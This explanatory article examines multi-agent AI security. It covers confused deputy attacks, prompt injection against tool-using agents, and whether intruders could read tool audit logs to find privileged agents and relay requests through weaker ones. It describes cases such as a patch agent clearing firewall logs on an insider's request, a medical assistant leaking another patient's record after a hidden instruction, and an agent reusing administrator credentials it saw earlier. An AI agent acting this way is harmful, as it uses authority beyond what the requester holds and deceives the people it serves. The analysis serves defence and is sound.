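# Inferring agents' privileges from tool audit logs, and gaining privileges by relaying requests between agents

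## Agents, tools, permissions and audit logs

In a multi-agent AI system, several AI programs share work but hold different permissions. One may answer questions from the public and have access to almost nothing, while another moves money. This difference creates two security problems. Operators commonly keep a record of which program used which tool, and an intruder who reads it may be able to work out which programs hold the valuable permissions. Someone may also send a request to a program with few permissions, which passes it to a program with more permissions that carries it out using its own authority. Security researchers call the second program a confused deputy, a term from 1988.

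### Agents and tool calls

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, with its own instructions, memory and permissions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress on its task, acts with one of its tools, and observes the outcome before planning again. They do not count a program without such a loop as an agent. The language model only plans. Ordinary software around it, which they call the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back as input.

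A tool call is one request by an agent to a program outside the model, for example to query a database or make a payment. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes how a call works. The model receives a list of tool definitions, each with a name, a description and the inputs that the tool accepts. It then produces a short structured text that names a tool and fills in the inputs. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, where it can influence the next step.

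So the model only proposes actions on the database or the bank account, and other software, which holds the password or key, performs them. Up to four parties can be involved in a single action: the person who made the request, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service it calls. Surapani and colleagues argue that this separation brings back the confused deputy problem, because the authority used for an action may not belong to the person who asked for it.

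An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and hands the parts to specialist agents. Coding assistants already do this when they start several worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Reid and colleagues, who consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026, found a simpler pattern in customer service, where a router agent passes a query to a specialist in a single hand-off, usually with all of the original context. Few organisations were deliberately building systems of connected agents at that point, and the researchers had not yet seen any organisation link agents across business functions through explicit protocols. However, the software vendor ServiceNow already offers an orchestrator for work that spans departments.

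Agents can hand over work as free text or as a form with fixed fields. For both formats, Reid and colleagues list as a risk factor agents' tendency to treat requests from other agents as already approved.

Developers increasingly rely on two standards for these connections. One, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), defines how an agent finds and uses a tool. A server lists its tools on request, and the agent calls one by name with inputs in a set format. Which tools the server lists may depend on the caller's permissions. Downloads of MCP's software kits recently passed 400 million a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers added to public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that take actions.

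The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, standardises how one agent delegates work to another. *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide (Ghumare, 2026), describes the protocol in terms of four objects. An agent card lists an agent's identity, capabilities and address. A task is the unit of work, messages are what the agents send each other, and an artifact is the task's output. The delegating agent does not see the other agent's tools, memory or internal plans. A card could therefore list refunds as a capability without naming the payment tool the agent calls.

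### Whose permissions an agent uses

An agent's privileges are the actions a system allows it to take and the data it may use. To exercise a privilege, the agent normally needs a credential, which can belong to the agent, the person using it or the person who built it. Microsoft's products offer all three options.

An agent with its own credentials has what administrators call a service account, an account for a program instead of a person. In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, each published agent receives a separate identity in the company directory, and an administrator assigns roles to it. When the agent calls a tool, the platform obtains a token for the relevant service, which checks the agent's roles, not a human user's, before granting access. Agents still in development share one identity per project, which is convenient but means that any permission granted to one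 applies to all of them. Microsoft advises developers to publish an agent if it needs tighter control or its own audit trail.

Alternatively, the agent acts for a signed-in user. The platform exchanges the user's token for one that carries both the agent's identity and the permissions the user has delegated, so the agent can access only what that user can access. Microsoft cites customer support assistants as a common example.

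In Copilot Studio, another Microsoft product for building agents, the builder (or "maker") can connect a tool with a personal login, and everyone who uses the agent then acts through that login. Microsoft warns that a user might retrieve information or perform actions that only the builder's account permits, but the product still makes both the builder's and the user's credentials available by default. Administrators can switch off the builder's credentials, but then a live user must sign in for the tools to work, and agents that run on a schedule or in the background fail. These limitations probably explain much of why companies accept the arrangement.

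The choice of credentials limits what a user can get out of an agent. If the agent works with the user's credentials, a request for a file the user may not read fails at the file store. If it works with its own credentials or the builder's, the same request succeeds unless there is a separate check on who is asking.

Surapani and colleagues separate authentication, which establishes who sent a request, from authorisation, which determines whether the sender may take the requested action. Even a well-chosen token that correctly identifies an agent and carries a permission such as "email.send" may not specify which message the user wanted to send, or to whom.

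The standard rule for setting permissions is least privilege, which means that every program and user should work with only the permissions the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder set out the rule in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They argued that it limits the damage from an accident or error, and that it leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when a privilege may have been misused.

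*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) says that designers often give agents too much access. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre wrote this guidance with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. One example in the guidance is a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. In another, hypothetical example, a procurement agent gets broad access to finance systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and nobody reviews the permissions after the first day.

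### Prompt injection

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but they do not determine which text it follows. In prompt injection, an attacker puts text in an agent's input that the agent treats as an instruction. The attacker may type the text directly to the agent or, in indirect prompt injection, leave it in something the agent will read later, such as a web page or a document. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a phishing email whose text leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

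Tools make the problem worse because they bring in outside text and let the agent act on it. Surapani and colleagues point out that an email inbox is both a resource the agent needs permission to read and a place where strangers can leave instructions. The agencies judge that filters and input checks offer only partial protection. Surapani and colleagues go further, concluding that a system should treat a model's output as a proposal and have separate software decide whether to permit it.

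An attacker does not always need to disguise an instruction. In another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, an agent that installs security patches has write access across the file system. An insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clear the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow both. Even a perfect filter for hidden instructions would miss this request, because it is made openly. The attack succeeds because nothing checks whether the insider is allowed to order the logs cleared.

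### Why operators keep tool audit logs

A tool audit log is a stored record of tool calls, which usually includes the agent, the tool and the time of each call. Operators need one because it is hard to reconstruct what a group of agents did without it. An agent may start other agents, or a task may pass through a long delegation chain, the sequence of agents between the original requester and the tool, and operators do not always see this happen. Running the task again may not help, since the same prompt can lead an agent to act differently each time. If three agents had a part in a mistaken payment, an investigator needs a record of each step to find the one that went wrong.

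The agencies therefore recommend that developers log all tool use in human-readable form and keep a unified log of exchanges between agents. The MCP specification also advises developers to log tool usage for audits. Surapani and colleagues say that, beyond keeping logs, an organisation should be able to trace every consequential action to a person, show that it stayed within what that person delegated, and let the person contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably do all of this.

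Logs also have practical faults. Long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context make them bulky and repetitive, and the entries for one task may be scattered across several components. Even an accurate log can mislead. In the procurement example, when an intruder misuses the agent's permissions, the entries look legitimate because a trusted agent did perform the actions.

The agencies also advise operators to isolate agents in environments without write access to the logs, which keeps a compromised agent from altering or deleting records of its actions. This does not stop an intruder from reading the logs, and a format that is useful to a human investigator will be equally useful to a human intruder.

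### An example company

An imaginary online shop will serve as the example from here on. It runs four agents:

- The help agent answers anyone who opens the chat window on the shop's website.
- The records agent reads customer files, which hold names, addresses and past orders.
- The finance agent issues refunds through the payment system.
- The orchestrator takes requests that the help agent cannot settle and divides the work between the records agent and the finance agent.

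Each agent has its own service account. Customers have no accounts on the shop's internal systems, so the agents cannot act with a customer's permissions there.

| Agent | Search help articles | Read customer files | Issue refunds | May send tasks to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help agent | Yes | No | No | Orchestrator |
| Records agent | No | Yes | No | None |
| Finance agent | No | No | Yes | None |
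| Orchestrator | No | No | No | Records agent, finance agent |

The design limits each agent carefully when the agents are considered individually. No agent has more than one of the three tools, and the only agent that strangers can write to can only search help articles with its own tool. The shop's system is somewhat more advanced than what Reid and colleagues found to be usual in mid-2026, but it is not far-fetched. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar hypothetical system, in which an intruder starts from a faulty component in a support-ticket agent and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

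In a legitimate refund, a customer writes in the chat window that a parcel never arrived. The help agent passes the complaint to the orchestrator, which asks the records agent for the order and then instructs the finance agent to return the money. The payment system receives a valid request from the finance agent's account and pays. The log now has one entry for the file that the records agent read and another for the refund that the finance agent issued.

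The shop has no reason to publish its permission table, but each of those log entries reflects one cell of it. This raises the question of how much of the table an intruder could rebuild from the log. The customer's message also led to a refund even though it went to an agent with no power to issue one. A second question is how a person with no right to the money could get the same result.

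## The confused deputy problem

Long before language models, ordinary programs used their own authority for people who lacked it, as the shop's finance agent does. Norm Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), with a story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. He calls the story "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details.

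### Hardy's compiler

Tymshare's users could run a compiler stored in a system directory called SYSX. A user could give the compiler the name of a file, and it would write optional debugging output there.

The engineers also wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they had the compiler record this in a statistics file, STAT, in the same directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler a permission called a "home files license", which let it write to files in SYSX. The directory also held the company's billing information, in a file called BILL.

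A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing information.

Neither piece of software clearly broke a rule. The compiler wrote its output to the file the user named, which was its job. The operating system gave access to a program that was entitled to it.

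Hardy rejects several checks that the compiler might make. It could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and somebody with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. A ban on BILL alone would leave the other sensitive files in the directory exposed, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The output code became wrong only when the engineers added the licence for a different purpose, and to notice this they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

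He argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its licence. It was supposed to use the licence for statistics and the user's authority for debugging output, but it could not tell the operating system which one applied to a given request.

Tymshare first tried adding a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. A request to open BILL on the user's authority would then fail, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system also had authority mechanisms for things other than files. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

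### Ambient authority and capabilities

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) traces the accident to two properties of the system. The first is ambient authority, which the paper defines as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. For example, a Unix program requests a file by name and presents no credential. The second is the separation between the name of a resource and the right to use it. The user supplied the name BILL, the engineers had supplied the right to write in the directory, and the operating system combined the two.

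The shop's finance agent has ambient authority too, since nothing in its calls to the payment system says whose request it is carrying out.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT and use it whenever it recorded statistics. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user with no right to write to BILL would have no capability for it to give. The compiler would not need to inspect file names or look up permissions.

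The idea was already old. The blog Habitat Chronicles (2017) says it probably began with a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. Hardy says that capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms that systems built on them were usually smaller than the alternatives. He was not a neutral source, since he was by then senior architect at Key Logic and was describing the company's own capability-based operating system, KeyKOS.

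### Can the deputy just check the caller?

Most systems kept access lists, which record who may use each resource. The natural objection to Hardy is that a deputy can check the list itself. Before writing to BILL, the compiler could look up whether this user may write to it, and refuse if not.

A theoretical argument seems to support the objection. In a table of permissions with a row for each user and a column for each resource, an access list is one column and a user's set of capabilities is one row, so the two systems appear to store the same information.

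Miller and colleagues call this the "Equivalence Myth". They reply that the table is a snapshot that omits how permissions change and how a request refers to a resource. With access lists, programs refer to resources by names that carry no rights, so a program can always end up using a name from one party with a right from another. If the reference and the right are inseparable, nobody can direct a deputy to a resource that they are not allowed to use themselves. They also point out that access lists usually identify whole user accounts, because administrators could not keep a list up to date for every running copy of a program. Identifying only whole accounts makes it hard to give one run of a program less authority than another.

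Their argument is partly about how likely mistakes are, since they accept that no security model prevents bad programming and that even a program with separate keys can go wrong if it tries every key until one works. In *ACLs don't*, Tyler Close makes the stronger claim that access control lists (ACLs) cannot produce correct access decisions when more than two parties are involved, because the necessary information is lost as messages pass between the parties.

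Alan Karp, who works on the safety of AI agents, raises more practical problems in *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026), a mailing-list thread that Miller started. When the compiler updates its own log, it acts for itself, so the user's permissions are the wrong ones to check. In some settings, letting a deputy know what each requester may access would also breach company policy or even health-privacy law. Karp objects to the common belief that the deputy must have a bug, and his definition doesn't require one: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else."

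### What capabilities leave open

Karp's definition fits the compiler well but covers only part of the problem. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, wrote what they believe is the first formal definition of a program that is free from such attacks. For every resource that the attacker wants to alter, at least one of two things must hold:

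- Nothing the attacker does changes what ends up in the resource.
- The attacker could have written the same thing there directly.

They then proved that capabilities prevent the attack in Hardy's case but not every confused deputy attack. In Hardy's case, the attacker tells the deputy where to write. In other cases, the deputy already holds a reference to the target, and the attacker influences only what it writes. For example, a web server may copy a visitor's text into a database that the visitor cannot alter directly. Capabilities do not prevent this because they restrict who can name the database, and the visitor never names it.

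In Rajani and colleagues' model, capabilities stop every attack if privileged code never holds a reference to anything the attacker wants to alter. The researchers concede that this restriction would make a programming language useless for almost all practical purposes. They propose provenance tracking instead, which labels each value according to the least trusted party that influenced it and blocks low-trust values from protected resources. The full version also tracks influence on which branch of the program runs. It stops all the attacks in their model but adds work at runtime.

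Even then, developers have to mark the places where outside influence is intended. For example, a user who submits a longer program to a pay-per-use compiler should get a bigger bill, so the user must have some influence on the billing file.

The shop's refund case resembles the web server example more than the compiler one. The customer supplies only a story and perhaps an amount, and never names the payment system, which the finance agent can already access. Surapani and colleagues write that the confused deputy problem cannot arise under a strict capability discipline. The proof suggests that this claim is too strong, at least when an agent holds a capability as broad as "issue refunds". A capability for one refund on one order would leave the customer much less to influence, and some newer proposals for agents move toward such narrow capabilities.

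### Permission re-delegation on Android

The best early measurements come from Android phones. Android gave each app its own permissions, which the user approved at installation, and let apps send each other messages. In *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011), Felt, Wang and colleagues studied what they call permission re-delegation, in which an app with a permission performs a privileged task for an app without it and the user has no say. They treat it as a special case of the confused deputy.

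They surveyed 872 apps: the 16 core apps that came with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free apps and the 100 most popular paid ones. They counted an app as at risk if it had permissions and at least one unprotected component that other apps could call. This was true of 320 apps, or 37%, including 11 of the 16 core apps.

An app at risk is not necessarily vulnerable, since it may do nothing sensitive on request. The researchers therefore searched the core apps for paths from a public entry point to a protected function, and built working attacks from what they found. They confirmed 15 vulnerabilities in 5 apps. The Settings app, for example, would switch WiFi, Bluetooth or location tracking on or off when any app sent it the message its own buttons send. The search tool missed some kinds of path, so probably more than 5 of the 16 core apps are vulnerable. The researchers did not run the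 same search on the other 856 apps, so the 37% is not a rate of working attacks.

The study also shows how badly checking the caller worked when it depended on each developer remembering to do it. Android already let developers make this check, but among 50 randomly chosen apps with public components, only one used it to protect a component of the kind the researchers were studying. Felt and colleagues explain that most developers are not security experts and that the harm does not fall on the deputy's own app.

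They wanted the operating system to do the work instead, and built a mechanism called IPC Inspection (IPC stands for inter-process communication, the messages between programs). When a requester R sends a message to a deputy D, the system reduces D's permissions to those that both hold:

new permissions of D = permissions of D ∩ permissions of R

The sender keeps its own permissions. The rule applies along a chain of messages, so if one app messages a second and the second messages a third, the third keeps only the permissions that all three hold. A message can never add to an app's permissions. The system normally starts a separate copy of the receiving app to handle the message, so that it doesn't disrupt an app somebody is using. The prototype blocked every attack the researchers had found.

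The main drawback is that a requester may need permissions it never uses itself, so a defence against excess privilege could increase it. Beer Cloud, an app for finding bars that serve a particular beer, used a separate barcode scanner to read labels. Under the new rule, it would need permission to use the camera, even though the scanner already asked the user before acting. ScrobbleDroid, which posted a list of recently played songs, would need four extra permissions to communicate with the music player. The researchers suggested asking the user for temporary approval instead, but did not build this.

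They also chose not to reduce an app's permissions when it receives a reply, because too many legitimate apps would stop working. A malicious reply can therefore still mislead a privileged app.

Applying the rule literally in the example shop would stop every refund that starts in the chat window. Neither the help agent nor the orchestrator can issue refunds, so the finance agent would lose that permission when it received their request. The shop wants some customers to get refunds through an agent, but comparing whole sets of permissions cannot distinguish those customers from the rest.

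### A formal condition for agents

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state the problem for agents that act on behalf of a user. They write R for the set of permitted pairs, so that (a, b) ∈ R means that a may access b. A confused deputy attack occurs when an agent accesses a resource and both of these hold:

- (user, resource) ∉ R
- (agent, resource) ∈ R

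In their example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee isn't allowed to access the personnel database, but the agent is, for administrative work. If the agent runs the query, it uses its own permissions when it should use the employee's.

Siu and colleagues class the attack in this example as a failure of "source authorization", which they elsewhere test by checking whether an instruction came from an authenticated source. But the employee would pass that test, having logged in properly. Catching the problem requires both of the conditions above.

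Suppose a logged-in customer at the shop asks for another customer's address. The customer has no right to read that file, but the records agent does, and it reads the file. Both conditions hold, and this is plainly an attack.

The refund is less clear. If the resource is "the payment system", no customer has a right to it, and the conditions flag an honest refund for a lost parcel as well as a fraudulent one. The shop would have to define the resource more narrowly, for example as "a refund on this customer's undelivered order", and record that the customer is entitled to it. Most of the difficulty in applying the formula is in writing down R, and the shop's table of agents and tools has no rows for customers.

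The framework also assumes one agent and one authenticated user, but the shop's chat window is open to anyone, and a request passes through two other agents before it reaches the finance agent. Siu and colleagues say they do not specify how authorisation should carry over when one agent delegates to another, and relayed requests cause trouble at that step.

### Collusion, stolen credentials and prompt injection

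Several other attacks also end with somebody getting access they should not have, and they call for different defences.

In collusion, unlike in a confused deputy attack, both parties knowingly take part. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an Android example of each. In the collusion example, an app that can read Gmail credentials passes them to an app with internet access, which sends them out. Neither app could do this alone. In the confused deputy example, an app without location permission gets the phone's location through the system settings app, which has no part in the plan. IPC Inspection would not reliably stop a willing accomplice, because an app could store a request and carry it out later, when its full permissions had been restored. Felt and colleagues accepted this gap because they reasoned that a malicious app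 could abuse its permissions anyway.

An attack that uses stolen credentials may involve no deputy. An intruder who copies the finance agent's key can call the payment system directly. The shop can stop the intruder by replacing the key, but that won't stop a confused deputy, which uses its own valid key in the normal way. Siu and colleagues describe a borderline case in which a coding agent sees administrator credentials while debugging and reuses them days later for an unrelated check. No outsider stole anything, but the agent used authority that did not belong to its current task. Siu and colleagues classify this as a failure to keep data from separate sessions apart.

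An agent can become a confused deputy with or without prompt injection. The security firm Quarkslab built a medical assistant to demonstrate this. The assistant had a tool that returned any patient's record when given that patient's number. A logged-in patient asked for someone else's record and got it, without any hidden instructions. After the developers told the model to discuss only the current patient, the same request failed, but an instruction hidden in a document made the assistant return the record again.

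They fixed the tool, which now checks that the requested patient is the person logged in. The hidden instruction then failed, even with the original, weaker prompt. This is one home-made application running Claude 3 Haiku, an old and small model, so it cannot show how often current agents would follow such an instruction. The tool's flaw does not depend on the model, however, since the unprotected version would return any record requested. Checking the caller works well here because there is one user and one tool, and the application knows from the login session who is asking.

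Papers differ on whether prompt injection is a confused deputy problem. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a variant in which an agent acts on outside text with the user's authority. Siu and colleagues treat the two as separate, and define indirect injection as an instruction from an unauthenticated source that leads to an action outside the user's task. Separating them seems more useful for choosing a defence, because neither Quarkslab's first request nor the insider's request to clear the firewall logs needed an injection.

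### How agents differ from the compiler

Surapani and colleagues identify three differences between agents and the operating-system case. One is that an agent's decisions depend on its prompt and are partly random. Hardy's compiler would have overwritten the billing file every time, and an engineer could have read the code to find out why. An agent may refuse a request and then comply when somebody rewords it, so refusing in a test is weak evidence that it will refuse the next attempt.

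Agents also draw authority from more sources than the compiler did. The compiler had two, both on one machine with one operating system, and Tymshare's patch already worked poorly when programs needed more than two. An agent may act on the authority of a user, the company that runs it, other agents and outside services, and there may be no single component with a record of them all.

The remaining difference is how the malicious request arrives. Hardy's user supplied a file name where the compiler expected one. In indirect prompt injection, the instruction is in the material the agent needs for its work, and the person using the agent may be honest. Suppose a manager at the shop, who is entitled to approve refunds, asks an agent to summarise complaints, and one complaint contains an instruction to pay its author. A check on the manager's permissions would let the payment through, because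 the manager has the right to make it. The check would not cover the complaint's author, who lacks that right.

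## What a tool audit log shows about who holds privileges

Hardy's user had to know the billing file's name to overwrite it. Similarly, it helps someone who wants to exploit an agent to know which agents hold valuable privileges. A tool audit log is one place to find out, and how much it reveals depends on which fields the operator records.

### A log entry, field by field

*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers on agent security and related engineering, includes a sample log entry for a single tool call. Chen, Wang and colleagues warn that the entry is an illustration and not ready for real use, but it covers most of the fields that other designs include. In the sample, a coding agent reads a project's settings file to find out which testing software the project uses.

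The entry has a time, a session number and a user number. The session number links the calls from one piece of work, and the user number shows whose work it was. Across many entries, these numbers show which people's requests lead to which tools, though neither number is itself a permission. Some formats also record a second person. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway between agents and a company's software. The gateway's log has a field for the employee who approved an action, so it shows who can approve actions.

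Chen and colleagues' sample has no separate field for the agent's identity. It gives only the language model and the platform version, so if the shop's four agents ran on the same model, this part of the entry would not distinguish them. By contrast, OpenPort's log records the registered application and the key it used. *SMCP* (2026), a proposal for a more secure version of the Model Context Protocol, records the caller, the end user and any delegation chain. Without such a field, a reader can tell that somebody issued a refund, but not that it was the finance agent.

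The tool's name is often the most revealing part of the log. The sample also has a field for side effects, which separates tools that only read from tools that change something, even when their names are uninformative. OpenPort's log can also include a risk rating, which records the operator's judgement of how much damage a tool could do, with "high" reserved for actions such as permanent deletion and bulk export.

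The arguments show how an agent uses its permission. The sample gives the path of the file the agent read, and a refund entry would give an order number and an amount. Because arguments can contain personal data, Chen and colleagues suggest logging a hash (a fixed-length fingerprint of the text) instead of the text, although their sample includes both. Surapani and colleagues recommend redacting sensitive inputs. These measures protect customers but do much less to hide permissions, because the names of the agent and the tool remain readable.

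The sample also includes a short note on the purpose of the call. At the shop, a note such as "refund for undelivered parcel" would show something about when the finance agent pays that the amount alone would not.

The sample next records the policy decision, "allow", and the name and version of the policy that produced it. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a checking service that can allow a call, deny it or require a human's approval. The service logs the result of every rule as well as the decision. If the shop required approval for refunds above a certain amount, a long enough log would show roughly what that amount was.

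The remaining field describes the capability token, a temporary grant of permission. In the sample, it shows that the call was within the token's scope and that the token had 2,847 seconds left. In a companion example from Chen and colleagues, a token lasts 3,600 seconds. A reader who knew this could infer that the platform had issued or renewed the token about twelve and a half minutes earlier. Their example policy also logs a hash of the token. Nobody can make a call with the hash, but entries with the same hash come from the same grant.

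These fields describe one call by one agent. For work that passes between agents, *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes adding a field that records the requesting agent's identity, a link to the matching entry in that agent's log, and the scope of the authority it delegated. The field shows which agent made each request and which received it, even when an attack passes through several agents.

### Stated permissions and inferred ones

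Some log entries state a permission, while others only show an agent using one. Three imaginary entries from the shop's log illustrate the difference:

| Time | Agent | Tool | Arguments | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Records agent | Read customer file | Order 5518 | Allow |
| 10:02:14 | Finance agent | Issue refund | Order 5518, £38 | Allow |
| 10:07:40 | Records agent | Issue refund | Order 5520, £12 | Deny: no permission for this tool |

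A reader can infer from the two successful calls that the records agent is allowed to read at least some customer files and the finance agent is allowed to issue at least some refunds. The refusal shows directly that the records agent lacks permission to use the refund tool. Such refusals can occur without an attack because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, agents sometimes call the wrong tool.

Successful calls show only the minimum that an agent can do. In OpenPort, each tool t requires a set of permissions, ReqScopes(t), and an agent a can use the tool only if its own set, Scopes(a), contains all of them. If T(a) is the set of tools that the agent has used successfully, and its permissions have not changed in the meantime, it follows that:

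⋃ ReqScopes(t), for all t in T(a), ⊆ Scopes(a)

The agent may have many more permissions than its calls show. If a procurement agent could read everyone's email but never has, a plain list of calls would not show that permission. Excessive permissions often go unused, so inference from calls tends to miss them. A log with the fields that Surapani and colleagues recommend might reveal them, because each entry would include the claims in the agent's token, and a token can list permissions that the agent has never used.

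Refusals can also be harder to interpret than the one in the table. OpenPort's gateway checks each request in a fixed order: credential, network address, rate limit, permission for the tool, finer policy rules and, last, the boundary between one organisation's data and another's. The log can record a code for the first check that failed. A failure at the last check implies that the agent has permission for the tool. The code for a policy refusal doesn't by itself show whether the agent has permission, because the gateway uses it both for a forbidden network address, which it checks before the permission, and for a forbidden query, which it checks afterwards.

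Zhu and colleagues print a sample log entry in which an agent's request to use a tool that permanently deletes transactions has the status "denied". The agent still has permission to request deletions, because the entry has a draft number and the gateway creates drafts only for requests that pass its authorisation checks. The gateway refused only to carry out this deletion without a human's approval.

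With enough entries, a reader could probably fill in most of the "yes" cells for tools in the shop's permission table. Working out which agents may send tasks to which others would be harder. In the imaginary log, the refund comes three seconds after the file lookup and concerns the same order, which suggests a single task, but nothing in the log shows that the orchestrator handed out both parts. A delegation field would record that. Without one, the reader has to guess from timing and matching details, and how often such guesses are right would have to be tested.

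### The threat list of March 2026

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) state the threat explicitly and publicly in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*. They wrote it for Crew Scaler, an organisation awaiting nonprofit status, in response to a request for information from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Most of it is a long list of threats.

Attribution logs record which agent did what and for whom, so they could reveal which agents handle sensitive operations and which employees use them. In one example, finance staff mainly use an accounting agent, while executives have access to every agent. Tool-call logs could expose the parameters of each call and, in a system of several agents, the usual behavior of every agent. Error messages could reveal how a tool works internally, and if agents share a conversation history, each agent can see the errors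 that others cause.

The list also includes success rates, because intruders could use them to see which agents use a tool most effectively and compromise those. Success rates are less related to privilege, since an agent whose calls succeed 60% of the time may have the same permissions as one whose calls succeed 95% of the time. The difference would bear on permissions only if the calls failed because they were refused, not because their inputs were badly written.

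One entry in a group on tools and plugins describes how intruders could infer privilege levels from audit logs, on the premise that "agents invoking payment tools have higher privilege". They could then compromise an agent with lower privileges and use it to relay requests to the more privileged one.

The premise is plausible, and the shop's log would single out the finance agent. But "higher" implies that permissions can be ranked, and often they can't. The finance agent can issue refunds but cannot read customer files, and the records agent can do the reverse. Which agent is more valuable to an intruder depends on whether the intruder wants money or addresses.

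The entry is only four sentences long. Nguyen and colleagues do not say how often the inference would be right, or why the more privileged agent would comply. They cite three papers from 2026, on the security of AI agents in general, cues for delegating tasks, and a method of coordinating agents on complex queries. Judging by their titles, none is about what logs reveal.

The way they made the list explains some of this. They started from an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems and prompted a generative AI model to look for possible threats in each component and explain how each differed from the known risks of single agents. This produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed them for plausibility and technical accuracy, and the team revised or removed any that were redundant, mischaracterised or out of scope. They had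 not finished searching the literature for each threat when they published.

This is a reasonable way to find possibilities that a smaller team might overlook. But a model asked to find threats in every component will usually find some, and a reviewer can judge whether an attack makes sense without knowing whether it would work. The researchers acknowledge in their disclaimer that the entries are plausible attack vectors, which do not necessarily correspond to confirmed vulnerabilities or observed attacks. They report no test of inferring privileges from a log.

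For the paper, the researchers scored 16 security frameworks from 1 to 3 on how much guidance each offers on 193 main threats. Data leakage averaged 1.34, the second-lowest of nine categories. A low score means the frameworks offer little advice on a threat, not that the threat is serious. The scores also apply to whole groups of entries, so the entry on inferring privileges has no score of its own.

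### What has to be true for the threat to matter

An intruder gains from this kind of inference only if they can read the log, the agents differ in privilege, and the log identifies each agent consistently.

A system's designers choose who can read the audit log. Zhu and colleagues require that an agent's credentials not be enough to read the audit records. If the shop followed this rule, an intruder who took over the help agent could not read the log with that agent's credentials alone. But other records may be easier to reach. Zhu and colleagues allow separate, more detailed operational logs for debugging, under different access controls. Nguyen and colleagues warn that popular software for building agents can log every tool call or whole conversations, and that companies often collect these records in one place, where several agents can see them.

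Least privilege creates differences between agents that can show up in a tool audit log. If all four of the shop's agents used one account that could do everything, nobody could tell from the log which of them held which privileges. This isn't a good argument against least privilege, because with a shared account, an intruder who controlled the help agent could already do everything and would have no need to look for a stronger agent.

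Many systems probably don't give agents consistent identities. Nguyen and colleagues observe that agents often share keys or generic service accounts, and they describe chains of plugins in which the final service sees only the platform's identity. In both cases, someone reading the log could not tell which agent had acted. Nguyen and colleagues also describe attacks in which a compromised agent makes its calls appear to come from another, which would lead the reader to blame the wrong agent. Some threats on the list therefore make the privilege inference less reliable. But companies have a reason to provide consistent identities, since investigators need them too. The shop already does this by giving each agent its own service account.

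Even then, the log may add little to what an intruder can learn elsewhere. A name like "finance agent" strongly hints at the agent's privileges. Agent cards advertise what agents can do, and Nguyen and colleagues list the enumeration of shared tool registries as a separate threat. A customer who wants an undeserved refund doesn't need to know that the finance agent exists, because the orchestrator will choose the right agent for the request. The log is probably more useful in a large system where names are uninformative, or where agents' real permissions differ from the advertised ones.

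### Precedents in ordinary networks

Even in systems without AI agents, intruders read logs and look for powerful accounts. ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques maintained by the US nonprofit MITRE, has entries for both activities. According to its *Log Enumeration* entry, logs can reveal user accounts, vulnerable software and other machines on the network. Intruders may also target the central systems where companies gather their logs.

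MITRE ATT&CK's *Permission Groups Discovery* (2020) covers attempts to find out which users and groups have elevated permissions, which can help an intruder choose later targets. It adds that in cloud services, intruders may look up who has access to a particular stored object. They can then target one of those accounts or use one they already control.

These precedents make it plausible that intruders would be interested in agents' logs, but they don't establish that the logs would be a good source of information about permissions. In the cloud examples, intruders query the system directly for group memberships and access lists, which is simpler and more reliable than inferring permissions from activity. An intruder who could do the same at the shop would have little reason to study its log.

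### Whether someone who can read the log has already won

An intruder who can read a company's security logs sometimes already has so much access that they don't need to infer anyone's privileges. OpenPort's demonstration version displays the audit log in the same administrative interface used to approve drafts and issue keys, so an intruder with full control of that interface could create a key with the permissions they wanted. Logs may also contain working credentials by mistake, which Zhu and colleagues list among their main threats. Someone who finds the finance agent's key in a log can use it directly.

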